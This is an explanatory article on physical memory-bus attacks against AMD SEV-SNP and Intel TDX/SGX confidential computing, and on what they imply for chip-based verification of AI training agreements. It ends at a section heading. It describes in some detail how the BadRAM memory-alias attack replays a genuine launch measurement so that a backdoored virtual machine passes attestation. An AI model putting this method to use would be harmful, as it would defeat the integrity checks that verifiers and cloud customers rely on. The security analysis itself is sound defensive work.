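# Memory-bus attacks on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and what they mean for GPU attestation in AI governance

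## What a confidential CPU–GPU server proves, and to whom

Confidential computing is a group of processor features for running software safely on a machine that someone else controls. The processor keeps a program's code and data out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and of the machine's administrators. It can also issue a signed statement of which software it started, called an attestation. The protected part of the processor is a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel and AMD sell server processors with TEEs, and in 2023 Nvidia extended the idea to the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train AI models.

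Signed reports of which software a chip started have interested people who work on AI governance. A regulator could perhaps use them to check that a company follows the rules on training large models, and one state could perhaps use them to check another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features inside AI chips as one of six ways to verify an agreement. The other five rely on devices outside the chips, such as power meters, or on people, such as whistleblowers. Between December 2024 and October 2025, though, researchers with cheap equipment and physical access to AMD and Intel servers broke the protection that the reports rely on. How much that damages the governance idea depends on who uses the reports, and for what.

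### The parts of the server

A server for AI training has one or two main processors, called host CPUs, that run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran their tests on a current server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied an older server with two 84-core AMD EPYC processors and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

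The host CPU keeps its working data on memory modules called DIMMs, which are narrow circuit boards that slot into the motherboard. Data travels between the CPU and the DIMMs over a set of electrical connections called the memory bus. A technician can pull out a faulty DIMM and replace it. GPU memory is much harder to reach because the manufacturer seals it into the same package as the GPU chip, and Gu and colleagues point out that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of ruining the silicon. A link called PCIe connects the CPU to the GPUs, and a faster one, NVLink, connects the GPUs to each other.

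The hypervisor is a program that runs on this hardware and divides one physical machine among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Normally the hypervisor can read and change anything inside them. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE. The hypervisor still starts it, gives it processor time and can switch it off, but the CPU encrypts its memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it or altering it undetected.

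Suppose the owner of a hall full of such servers has agreed to limits on AI training. The owner declares one training job, specifying the code, the dataset, the GPUs, the dates (March to June) and the resulting model. A verifier, who may work for a regulator or a rival state, wants evidence that the GPUs ran that job and nothing else. The owner refuses to hand over the code, data or model because a competitor could use them. Baker and colleagues consider roughly this kind of job, run on thousands of AI chips for months. Attestation is attractive here because it might convince the verifier without revealing the code, data or model.

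### How attestation works

The chain starts in the factory, where the vendor fixes a secret key in the chip, typically by burning it into microscopic fuses, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is the vendor's promise that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the secret key, but not to produce one.

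When the machine starts the protected software, the hardware first computes a hash of it, called a measurement. This is a short string of digits that comes out completely different if a single bit of the software changes. The verifier sends the machine an unpredictable random number. The hardware puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with its attestation key, whose certificate leads back to the vendor.

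In symbols, if *m* is the measurement, *c* the random challenge and *k* the attestation key, the device returns *m*, *c* and the signature Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *c*), where ‖ means "joined to". The verifier accepts the report if four things hold:

- an unbroken and unrevoked line of certificates runs from the vendor's root key to the public half of *k*;
- the signature matches that public key;
- *c* is the number the verifier has just sent, which rules out an old report from a time when the machine was behaving;
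- *m* is on the verifier's list of approved software.

Nvidia's GPUs follow the same pattern with a longer chain, which has five certificates in Gu and colleagues' reconstruction. The GPU computes its attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its own firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. Its report has room for 64 measurements, which the checking program compares with the reference values Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The program uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one.

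A measurement identifies software but does not show that the software is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) gives the example of a virtual machine image with a backdoor. The hardware will report the image's measurement correctly, but this will not reveal the backdoor to a verifier who does not already know about it. The verifier therefore has to read the owner's training software beforehand, or at least the part that keeps the records, and work out which measurement to expect. That software could then log the code, the data and the finished model, and sign the log. Baker and colleagues call this signed log a workload certificate and mention that a limited open-source version already exists.

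The other limit is that the four checks establish that someone used *k* to sign a particular message, but not where *k* was at the time. The verifier infers that a genuine chip made the signature because the vendor designed the chip so that *k* never leaves the protected hardware. If the owner could copy *k* out, they could write any measurement into a report, true or false, add the verifier's latest random number, sign it, and pass every check.

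Even if nobody could steal a key, a signed log would not prove that a server "ran only the declared job", because it shows that a job took place but not that the GPUs were idle for the rest of the month. The machine's administrator can switch Nvidia's confidential mode on or off, with the change taking effect at the GPU's next reset, so an owner could turn it off for a week, train something else and turn it back on. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the accuracy of declared uses and the absence of undeclared uses as separate problems. To cover both with chips alone, they would need chips that always start in a mode that produces certificates, with no way for the owner to skip or delete a certificate.

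### SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect part of a single application. The programmer puts the sensitive part, such as the code that handles a password database, in an enclave, and the CPU blocks the rest of the application and the operating system from accessing it. For remote attestation, the enclave relies on a second enclave, supplied by Intel, which signs a statement of the first enclave's measurement. This signed statement is called a quote. Each machine also has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the key that signs the quotes. SGX would be poorly suited to a large training job, but it is relevant here because Intel built TDX on top of it.

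That newer technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which arrived with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. It protects a whole virtual machine, so the owner's training software could run inside one with little or no change. A small program signed by Intel, the TDX Module, sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and takes over the sensitive parts of managing it, such as saving the contents of the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor interrupts. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a TDX user has to trust, among other things, the SGX enclaves that handle attestation and the Intel service that distributes PCK certificates. Anyone who can forge the signatures of those enclaves can also forge evidence about TDX machines, however well TDX protects the virtual machine itself.

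AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) likewise protects a whole virtual machine, but AMD assigns the sensitive work to a small, separate processor on the same chip. This AMD Secure Processor starts before the main cores, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, measures the software at launch and signs the attestation report with a key that it derives from the chip's fuses. AMD's designers assumed a hostile hypervisor. As Asad and colleagues explain, the hypervisor decides which physical memory backs each address that the virtual machine uses, so it could swap one page of memory for another, or for an older copy of the same page, without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP counters this with the Reverse Map Table, which records which virtual machine owns each page. The hardware checks the table when software accesses memory and raises a fault if the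 hypervisor has tampered with the mapping.

### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

Nvidia's design does not let a verifier ignore the host CPU and check only the GPU, even though the GPU has a TEE, a key and an attestation report of its own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV (preferably SEV-SNP) as a requirement for using confidential mode on both GPU generations. Gu and colleagues also write that the GPU's confidential mode "cannot operate independently".

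A GPU depends on a driver on the host to configure it, send it programs and data, and collect the results. In a confidential server, that driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. At start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys for all their traffic over PCIe. The virtual machine's memory holds the driver's copy of those keys, as well as the training code and data before they go to the GPU. The GPU accepts work only after its attestation report passes a check, and the program that does the checking can run in the same virtual machine. Someone who controls the virtual machine therefore has the session keys, the data and the power to reconfigure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

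Verifying the declared training job also depends on the CPU's attestation, and this dependence matters more. The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver version and configuration, but contains no hash of the owner's dataset or training program. Evidence that the GPUs were training the declared model has to come from the measured software in the virtual machine, and the CPU's attestation makes that software credible. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, accordingly calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor". A verifier with a valid GPU report and a worthless CPU report knows that a genuine, properly configured GPU exists somewhere, but knows very little about what it has been doing.

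With its Hopper generation, Nvidia extended the arrangement to a full server by introducing a mode that places eight GPUs and the four switches between them under one confidential virtual machine. Attestation in this mode also covers the switches. Asad and Grunseid found that the protections slowed training on eight B200 GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent, and slowed running finished models by 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system. They work for a company that develops confidential computing products, and they measured only the loss of speed, assuming that the protections were secure.

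Nvidia's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, joins 72 GPUs to 36 of Nvidia's own Vera CPUs, and Nvidia presents it as the first TEE to span a whole rack. Results from experiments on Intel and AMD memory do not automatically apply to it, though they are relevant to Hopper and Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD hosts, such as the two described above.

### The customer's adversary and the regulator's

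Suppose first that the training job belongs to a customer who rents the server from a cloud provider. The customer worries about the provider's software and the staff who can log in to it. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could copy the customer's model remotely, and so could anyone who stole the administrator's password. Confidential computing addresses this fear, but the customer must still trust the provider in one respect, that nobody in the data centre will physically attack the running machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, because the same company usually houses the hardware and runs the hypervisor, and the customer trusts it in the first role but not the second.

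The split is odd but has some justification. A physical attack on a rented server requires someone with equipment at the right rack, in view of colleagues and cameras, and it exposes the secrets of whoever happens to be using that machine. The provider also risks losing other customers if the attack becomes public. A customer with ordinary secrets might reasonably accept the remaining risk, but one who fears a bribed technician or a secret government order has less reason to.

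Almost none of this reassurance applies in the governance case, because the suspect is the owner, who employs the guards and technicians and decides where the cameras point. The owner can take a server out of the hall for a month, buy a second one to practise on, and wreck a few processors. A state that wants to hide a large training run can assign a team of engineers to the attack. Baker and colleagues list untrusted surroundings among the inherent difficulties of relying on AI chips for verification, and they extend the point to the CPUs in the same cluster. They suggest physical monitoring, for instance with tamper-evident cameras, but the verifier then relies on the cameras as well as the chips.

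The attacker's goal is also different. A thief in the cloud wants the customer's model and data, but the owner in the example already has these, along with the code, and gains nothing by reading them out of memory. The owner would instead want the attestation key, which they could use to sign reports about training jobs that never happened. Without the key, the owner might still let the hardware measure the approved software as it starts, then alter what the software does without changing the report. A cloud customer could dismiss an attack that takes hours of undisturbed work on an opened server, but the same attack may be practical for a dishonest owner.

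A domestic regulator is better placed than a rival state because it can send inspectors and question employees under oath. But if it relies on attestation instead, it needs to know, as the rival state does, whether the proof still holds when the owner can open the server.

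## What the design documents promise against someone holding the machine

Someone who owns a server can open it and reach the DIMMs and the memory bus. Intel and AMD both treat the processor package as the boundary of protection. Data is readable inside the package, and the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the DIMMs. How easily an owner can attack that data therefore depends on how the processor encrypts memory and what it checks when the data comes back. Engineers at both companies have described this publicly. Intel's design changed a great deal between 2015 and 2021, mostly in ways that help an owner who wants to attack it.

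### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can offer three guarantees, and a design can offer one without the others. Confidentiality means someone who reads the DIMM learns nothing about the data. Integrity means the processor detects whether someone has altered the data. Freshness means the processor reads back the latest version it wrote, not an older copy.

Freshness is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the owner's training software keeps a count of completed steps in memory. When the count is 1,000, the owner copies the encrypted block that holds it, waits until the count reaches 50,000, and puts the old block back. The owner cannot read the block and has not altered its contents, but the software resumes counting from 1,000 and its log leaves out 49,000 steps.

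Processors usually protect integrity with a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The processor stores the tag with the data and recomputes it on reading. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag for altered data. But the owner can still pass this check by putting back the old block in the example along with its original tag, which the processor computed when it wrote the block. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), which concerns the memory of AI accelerators, describes this gap and the standard remedy, a tree of tags whose root stays inside the chip.

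Freshness also matters for attestation. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) considers an attacker who runs a forged program and records its encrypted image. The attacker then loads the genuine program, lets the processor measure it, and swaps in the recorded image. Without freshness, the processor would keep attesting to the genuine program while the forged one ran, and a chip owner could use this to deceive a verifier.

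### Counters and a tree in the first SGX

Gueron's paper describes the Memory Encryption Engine, the hardware unit that gave the first SGX processors all three guarantees. The engine works on 64-byte pieces of memory called cache lines. Each line in the protected region has its own version counter, 56 bits long, and the engine advances the counter at every write. It encrypts a line as four 16-byte blocks, and for each block it computes

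*C* = *P* ⊕ E<sub>K</sub>(address, block number, version)

Here *P* is the data, *C* is the ciphertext, E<sub>K</sub> is the standard cipher AES under a secret key *K*, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The version for a given address never repeats while the key is in use, so writing the same data to that address twice produces unrelated ciphertexts. An observer on the bus can still see which lines the processor writes and when. Gueron states that hiding this was not an objective of the engine.

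To protect integrity, the engine gives each line a 56-bit tag that depends on the ciphertext, the address and the version. If a tag doesn't match, the engine discards the data and locks the memory, and the machine has to restart with new keys. An attacker guessing tags therefore gets one attempt per restart, with a 1 in 2<sup>56</sup> chance of success. Gueron assumes one attempt per millisecond, which is very generous to the attacker, and calculates an expected time of about two million years on one machine.

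There are too many version counters to keep inside the processor, so they sit on the DIMMs, where an attacker could replace a line, its tag and its version together. The engine therefore protects the counters in the same way as the data. It packs eight versions into a line and gives that line a tag that depends on another counter one level up. It packs eight of those counters into a line with its own tag, and so on. The counters at the top of this tree occupy 4 KB of storage inside the processor.

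If the owner restores an old memory line with its old tag and version, the check against the next counter up fails. If the owner restores that counter too, the check fails one level higher. At the top level, the processor checks against a counter that the owner cannot reach without breaking into the chip.

The tree uses memory and slows the processor's reads. In Gueron's example layout, a protected region of 128 MB leaves 96 MB for programs. If none of the relevant counters are cached, the processor must fetch six lines from the DIMMs to read one. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2 to 14 per cent, averaging 5.5 per cent, but tested only one program, which played Go and fitted inside the protected region. A program too large for the region would have been slowed further by moving data in and out.

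### Why Intel gave up the tree

Cloud customers wanted enclaves to hold whole applications, which need far more than 96 MB. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), written by the engineers who adapted SGX for servers and first published by Intel in March 2021, explains the problem. The engineers could have enlarged the storage inside the processor, but that storage would have had to grow in proportion to the memory it protected. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor then has one more line to fetch and check.

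The newer SGX protects up to 512 GB per processor, according to *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025). Extending Gueron's 128 MB layout to that size with the same 4 KB root would have taken four more tree levels. The worst-case read would then have fetched ten lines instead of six, and the tags and counters would still have occupied about a quarter of the protected region.

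Johnson and colleagues removed the tree so that memory protection would add only the small delay of encryption itself. Wilke calls the result scalable SGX and the earlier version classic SGX, and gives the classic limit as 256 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes the change as a move from 512 MB to 1 TB. Its upper figure matches Wilke's for a server with two processors. Either lower figure would be far too small for a virtual machine feeding eight GPUs. Intel has since dropped classic SGX from its consumer processors too, partly for performance reasons according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

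Intel kept the full set of guarantees for one path outside the package, the link that carries protected data between a server's two processors. For this link, Johnson and colleagues specify encryption with a counter, an integrity check and replay protection. These protections add much less overhead on a link than they would in memory, because the processor at each end can count the messages that have passed. A DIMM can't keep a trusted count, so the processor would have to track every line of memory itself.

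### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Scalable SGX and TDX encrypt each 16-byte block of memory with a method called AES-XTS, and SEV-SNP uses either the same method or a close relative. In outline, the processor computes

*C* = E<sub>K1</sub>(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *K1* is a secret AES key and *T*, called the tweak, is a string that the processor derives from the block's address and a secret of its own. Because *T* differs from address to address, the same data stored in two places gives two different ciphertexts. Moving a ciphertext block to a different address is also no use, since it will decrypt to nonsense there.

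Unlike the classic SGX formula, this one has no version counter. The key stays the same while the virtual machine runs, as does the tweak for each address, so only a change in the data can change *C* at a given address. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program writes a block of zeros to some address, then a block of ones, then zeros again, the sequence Chuang and colleagues use to illustrate the weakness. Each letter in the table stands for a 16-byte string that appears on the memory bus.

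| Write | Data | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext in classic SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zeros | *X* | *F* |
| 2 | ones | *Y* | *G* |
| 3 | zeros | *X* | *H* |

When the data is all zeros, *P* ⊕ *T* equals *T*, so *X* is E<sub>K1</sub>(*T*) ⊕ *T* both times. An observer who sees *X*, *Y*, *X* can tell that the block has returned to its earlier value, but not that this value is zeros. If the observer can work out from other evidence what the program wrote on one occasion, they can recognise that value whenever it returns to the same address. In 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail used such repetitions to recover attestation keys.

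The table also shows why freshness is lost. The *X* from the first write is identical to the *X* from the third, and nothing in it records when the processor wrote it. If the owner puts *X* back after the second write, the program reads zeros and carries on. Integrity is lost too, because any 16 bytes will decrypt to something, so the encryption alone will not alert the processor to an altered ciphertext. The owner cannot, however, choose what an invented ciphertext will decrypt to.

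These problems require separate fixes. A value that changed with every write would hide the repetition. Restoring freshness would also require the processor to store the current value somewhere the owner can't reach, and Intel removed the tree to avoid that overhead.

AMD has changed its encryption mode between processor generations, and published descriptions differ slightly. Wilke gives 128-bit AES in a mode called XEX for all SEV-SNP processors. Asad and colleagues, writing later and in more detail, give that mode for the Milan generation and 256-bit AES-XTS for Genoa and its successors. XTS is a standardised construction based on XEX, and a customer can require it through the virtual machine's launch policy. The upgrade makes little difference to an owner watching the bus, who does not need to guess the key and so is not hindered by a longer one. In both modes, the tweak depends on the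 address and not on the time of writing.

When a virtual machine hands control back to the hypervisor, the processor saves the contents of its registers to memory. Wilke reports that newer AMD firmware mixes a fresh random value into this saved state before encrypting it, so the same register contents no longer produce the same ciphertext. The rest of the virtual machine's memory is encrypted without a fresh random value.

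### Access rules in place of freshness

Without the tree, Intel also had to guard against software attacks. The old engine would have caught a hypervisor that altered an enclave's memory by an indirect route, because the tags would not have matched. In the new design, Intel had to block those routes. AMD faced a similar task with SEV-SNP, because its SEV line never had a tree and earlier versions let the hypervisor write to a virtual machine's encrypted memory.

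AMD's main defense is the Reverse Map Table. According to AMD's January 2020 white paper, *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More*, the table is meant to ensure that a virtual machine reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an error. AMD calls this integrity, though it includes what other authors call freshness.

The table has one entry for each 4 KB page, giving the page's owner and the address where it should appear in the owner's memory. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a virtual machine, so the hypervisor cannot put an old copy back. The hypervisor could instead assign a different physical page to the same address, but the hardware marks every newly assigned page as unvalidated, and only the virtual machine can accept it. If the virtual machine encounters an unvalidated page at an address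 it has already accepted, it can detect the problem and stop.

These rules protect against a hostile hypervisor, provided that the virtual machine never accepts the same address twice. But the table does not record what a page contained or when the virtual machine last wrote to it. The hardware keeps old data out by blocking the write that would put it there, and it cannot recognise old data that arrives by another path. An interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a DIMM, can alter traffic on the bus without going through the processor's checks. Asad and colleagues claim that the hardware "detects any tampering with guest memory", which is too strong once the attacker has physical access.

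AMD originally let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's pages, on the reasoning that it would see only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so the hypervisor could read the same block repeatedly and look for repeated values, and researchers used this to build practical attacks that ran entirely in software. Newer AMD processors offer Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the memory controller from returning a virtual machine's ciphertext to other software. The attestation report shows whether it is on. The feature does not change the encryption, so the repetitions still appear on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues point out that it does not protect against someone with physical access to the bus.

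Intel's scalable SGX blocks software outside an enclave from reading or writing the enclave's memory. It marks each line an enclave writes, using one of the extra bits that server memory has for error correction. Software outside the enclave that reads a marked line gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

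The ownership bit mainly defends against memory aliasing, where two addresses that the processor treats as different lead to the same memory cell. If one address is inside the protected region and the other is outside, software could use the outside address to bypass the access rules, and the bit catches this. It does not help if both addresses are inside the region, because a malicious enclave's writes also set the bit. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no hardware to detect such aliases while the machine was running, so Intel's firmware tests the protected region at start-up for addresses that overwrite each other.

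AMD also added a start-up check after the BadRAM attack in December 2024, and its attestation reports now show whether the check has finished. A start-up check works if the alias comes from a memory module that misreports its size, because the module will normally still be misreporting it when the firmware runs the check. It cannot catch a device that works normally during start-up and redirects addresses afterwards, which is how Battering RAM got past it in 2025. The ownership bit also doesn't provide freshness against someone with access to the memory bus, who could restore an enclave's old data together with the bit that was set when the enclave wrote it.

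For TDX, Intel also offers a message authentication code as an alternative to the ownership bit alone. According to Wilke, the code is 28 bits long and is stored on the DIMM with the data. A random alteration has about one chance in 268 million of passing, so the code protects integrity if the system prevents repeated attempts. Intel lists this mode for its fifth-generation Xeon and for Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, and says it can help against attacks that use aliases. But because no counter is stored inside the processor, an attacker can replay an old line with its old code and it will still pass. The code also doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

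### What the threat models say about physical attackers

A threat model is a vendor's list of the attacks that its product should and should not withstand. AMD's is in Table 1 of the 2020 white paper, which has two rows for physical attacks. "Offline DRAM analysis" covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone removes the memory chips from a machine and reads what is left on them, and AMD marks it as mitigated in every version of SEV. "Active DRAM corruption", with the example "Manipulate DDR bus while VM is running", has no mark for any version. (DDR is the standard type of server memory.)

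The accompanying text says that attacks on the bus of a running machine are out of scope because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources to perform". The table credits SEV-SNP with protection against replay and memory aliasing, which could mislead someone who reads only the row titles. The aliasing example involves a hypervisor, and AMD's explanation of the replay defence concerns untrusted software writing to memory. The table also has no row for someone who passively watches the bus of a running machine, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Unlike a cold-boot attacker, who sees the memory only once, this observer sees it change over time.

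Intel's statement is more exact. Johnson and colleagues compare classic and scalable SGX in a table that separates software attackers from hardware attackers. Scalable SGX keeps all three guarantees against software. Against hardware attackers, the comparison looks like this:

| Guarantee against a hardware attacker | Classic SGX | Scalable SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, with a restriction |
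| Integrity | Yes | No |
| Freshness ("anti-replay") | Yes | No |

A footnote explains that confidentiality holds only against attackers who see the ciphertext "once and not while the system is changing the data". That excludes an interposer that records traffic on a running server. Intel had therefore published the essential weakness more than four years before WireTap, in a paper mostly about servers with several processors. The same paper opens with hardware owners who want to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", and a customer who relies on that sentence without reading the footnote will overestimate the protection.

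Independent reviewers had noticed the gap in TDX as well. Cheng and colleagues at IBM assumed that attackers could probe the memory bus, and wrote in 2023 that there was "no defense against physical attacks that roll back arbitrary memory regions". But they expected the secrets in the processor's fuses to stay safe, and they counted attacks on attestation among those TDX should resist.

On Intel machines those expectations are hard to reconcile. The processor derives the PCK from a fused secret, and an Intel enclave uses the PCK to certify the keys that sign quotes. Like any program, this enclave can have its working data written out to the DIMMs, so attestation depends on the same deterministic encryption that protects other enclaves. An owner could try to extract the PCK while the enclave is using it, without reading the fuses. AMD's attestation key belongs to the separate Secure Processor,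 so watching a virtual machine's memory does not expose the key in the same way, though the owner may still be able to steal the virtual machine's secrets or interfere with its operation.

In their design documents, neither AMD nor Intel claims that its current servers can withstand an owner with an interposer on the memory bus. Excluding an attack also affects how the vendor responds if it succeeds. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, for example, cites Table 1 as the company's reason for not releasing a fix.

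The documents are not enough to determine how hard the attack is. For classic SGX, Gueron could estimate the difficulty in years because an attacker had to guess a tag, and the tag's length determines how long guessing takes. No such calculation exists for a design that accepts old data as genuine. The difficulty then depends on the price of equipment that can keep up with the bus, the skill needed to fit it, and how long the owner can work undisturbed. AMD judged in 2020 that the attack would take significant resources but gave no figure, and that judgment needs testing on a real server.

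## Experiments that redirect memory addresses: BadRAM and Battering RAM

AMD's judgment that bus attacks take significant resources was consistent with prices in 2020. One team had used a $170,000 interposer to track an SGX processor's memory accesses, and according to Wilke, the device may not have been fast enough to alter or replay data. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues then broke SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of parts (*BadRAM*, 2025). They made the attack public in December 2024, and AMD released a fix. In 2025, researchers from the same group bypassed the fix with a $50 device, in an attack they named Battering RAM.

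Both attacks rely on memory aliasing, where two addresses lead to one cell.

### Two addresses, one cell

A memory module with eight cells needs three address bits, giving addresses from 000 to 111. Suppose the module's configuration data lists sixteen cells instead. The processor then sends four address bits, but the module ignores the extra one because it has no connection for it. Addresses 0101 and 1101 therefore both reach cell 101. The BadRAM paper calls the ignored bit a ghost bit.

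The processor applies its access rules to addresses and has no way to see which cell the module selects. In SEV-SNP the rules are in the Reverse Map Table. If each cell in the example stands for a page, the table might contain these two entries:

| Address the processor sends | Cell the module selects | Owner in the Reverse Map Table |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 101 | virtual machine |
| 1101 | 101 | hypervisor |

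If the hypervisor tries to write to 0101, the hardware blocks the write because the page belongs to the virtual machine. If the hypervisor writes to 1101, the hardware allows it because that page belongs to the hypervisor. But the data still goes to cell 101 and overwrites whatever the virtual machine had stored there. The processor's ownership check works correctly, but it protects the virtual machine only if different addresses lead to different cells.

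The hypervisor gets only ciphertext when it reads through 1101. But it can copy the ciphertext, wait for the virtual machine to write something new, and put the copy back. When the virtual machine next reads 0101, it gets the old data intact, because the encryption has no way to detect that the data is out of date.

The relation between an address and its alias can be more complicated on real machines. The ghost bit matched a single bit of the physical address on the two Intel systems where the team mapped it. On the AMD system, memory was split into several chunks, each with its own relation. The team still found the aliases, and the server ran stably enough for the attacks.

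### False size data

Every DIMM has a Serial Presence Detect (SPD) chip, which stores the module's size, speed and serial number. Each time the server starts, its BIOS, the firmware that prepares the hardware, reads this chip and configures the processor's memory controller to match. The SPD chip has no authentication, so the server cannot detect changes to the chip's contents. The BadRAM team edited the contents to add one address bit, which doubled the module's apparent size. Servers usually have many DIMMs, but altering one was enough for the attack on SEV-SNP.

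The attacker needs administrator control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand, and one brief opportunity to handle the memory module. Once the altered module is in place, the attacker can do everything else remotely, and there is no extra device in the server for an inspector to find. Wilke mentions that a malicious employee or a compromised supplier could alter the module. For a chip owner, doing so would be no harder than routine maintenance.

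Locking the SPD chip does little to stop an owner. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, requires manufacturers to write-protect the size data on DDR4 and DDR5 modules, but also requires that someone with physical access can remove the protection. The team examined 24 modules and found two DDR4 models with no protection, which might let an attacker change the data from software alone, though those two did not fit the team's servers. The older DDR3 standard allowed a permanent lock, but the team got around it on a desktop computer by replacing the chip with a small computer that imitated it.

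An attacker who controls the BIOS could make it use a false memory size without modifying the module. Wilke considers this much harder, because a BIOS is complex and proprietary and the server may check its signature.

### The replaced launch measurement

BadRAM's most serious result concerns attestation. When the hypervisor starts an SEV-SNP virtual machine, it gives the machine's initial contents to the AMD Secure Processor, which encrypts them and computes the launch measurement. The Secure Processor stores this 48-byte measurement in the guest context, a page of ordinary memory that also holds the virtual machine's settings. The page is encrypted, and the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from writing to it.

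An alias removes the second protection, and two features of the design undermine the first. The hypervisor chooses which physical page holds the guest context, so it can choose the same page twice. The Secure Processor uses a single key of its own to encrypt every virtual machine's guest context, and that key changes only when the server restarts.

The team started the genuine virtual machine, copied its encrypted measurement, and shut it down. They then started a version with a backdoor, using the same page for its guest context. The Secure Processor correctly computed a different measurement. Before the launch finished, the team used the alias to overwrite the new measurement with the old ciphertext. The ciphertext decrypted to the genuine measurement because neither the key nor the address had changed.

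The Secure Processor had no other record of what it had loaded. If a customer specifies the expected measurement in advance, the Secure Processor will not start a virtual machine that does not match it. The backdoored machine passed this check. Any attestation report the virtual machine requests later will also contain the genuine measurement.

Such a report would pass all four of the verifier's checks. The attacker has made the Secure Processor sign a false statement by changing the data it was signing, without stealing the attestation key.

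To show what this could do to a customer, the team attacked a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. A small boot program sends the customer an attestation report. If the measurement in the report is right, the customer sends back the disk key, and the boot program unlocks the disk and starts the main system. The team put a backdoor in the boot program, through which the hypervisor obtained the disk key. Once the main system is running, the boot program is no longer accessible, so a customer who logs in cannot examine it.

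An owner who has agreed to limits on AI training could use the same method on the software that logs training. The verifier would approve one version, and the owner would run another that omits some of the training from the log. The attestation report would still come from a genuine AMD server and contain the approved version's measurement.

The team also tested the alias on virtual machines that were already running. They corrupted a block of one machine's memory, and they swapped two of its pages by editing the Reverse Map Table, which was unencrypted. Swapping pages is the basis of SEVered, an older attack that tricks a service inside the virtual machine into decrypting memory for the hypervisor. AMD had introduced the Reverse Map Table partly to prevent such attacks.

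### Why BadRAM failed on Intel's newer TEEs

The team tested altered modules on machines with four different TEEs. In the table, "read" means reading ciphertext, and "write" means changing protected memory without the processor stopping the attack.

| TEE | Test system | Read | Write | Replay | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | EPYC 7313P, DDR4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, before AMD's fix |
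| Classic SGX | Core i3-7100U, DDR4 | Yes | No | No | Counters and tree |
| Scalable SGX | Xeon 6330, DDR4 | No | No | No | Alias check |
| TDX | Xeon 5515+, DDR5 | No | No | No | Alias check |

Classic SGX did not check for aliases, and the machine started normally with an altered module. SGX's version counters and tree would still have exposed any replayed or altered data. But the alias revealed which 64-byte line an enclave had written to, because classic SGX produces new ciphertext at every write. The $170,000 interposer had also revealed this, along with the addresses that the enclave read.

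Scalable SGX and TDX lack the tree and rely on the two defences that Johnson and colleagues describe. The ownership bit covers aliases that lead into the protected region from outside, and the start-up check covers aliases within it.

The BadRAM experiments tested both defences. On the scalable SGX server, the team first made the protected region small enough that no two addresses in it were aliases. Enclaves ran normally, and reading their memory from outside through an alias returned zeros, as Intel had specified. When the team enlarged the region so that it contained aliases, the server failed to start. The TDX server did start, but neither TDX nor SGX would run with even one altered module installed.

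Intel had not published how its check works, and reviewers of the BadRAM paper described the experiments as the first independent confirmation that the check is effective. On recent Xeon processors, a dedicated trusted module performs the check without relying on the BIOS. That matters because the owner may control the BIOS, which passes the false memory size to the processor.

The team also studied the design of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a similar technology for Arm processors, but had no hardware to test. They concluded that it would probably need an alias check too.

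### AMD's firmware fix

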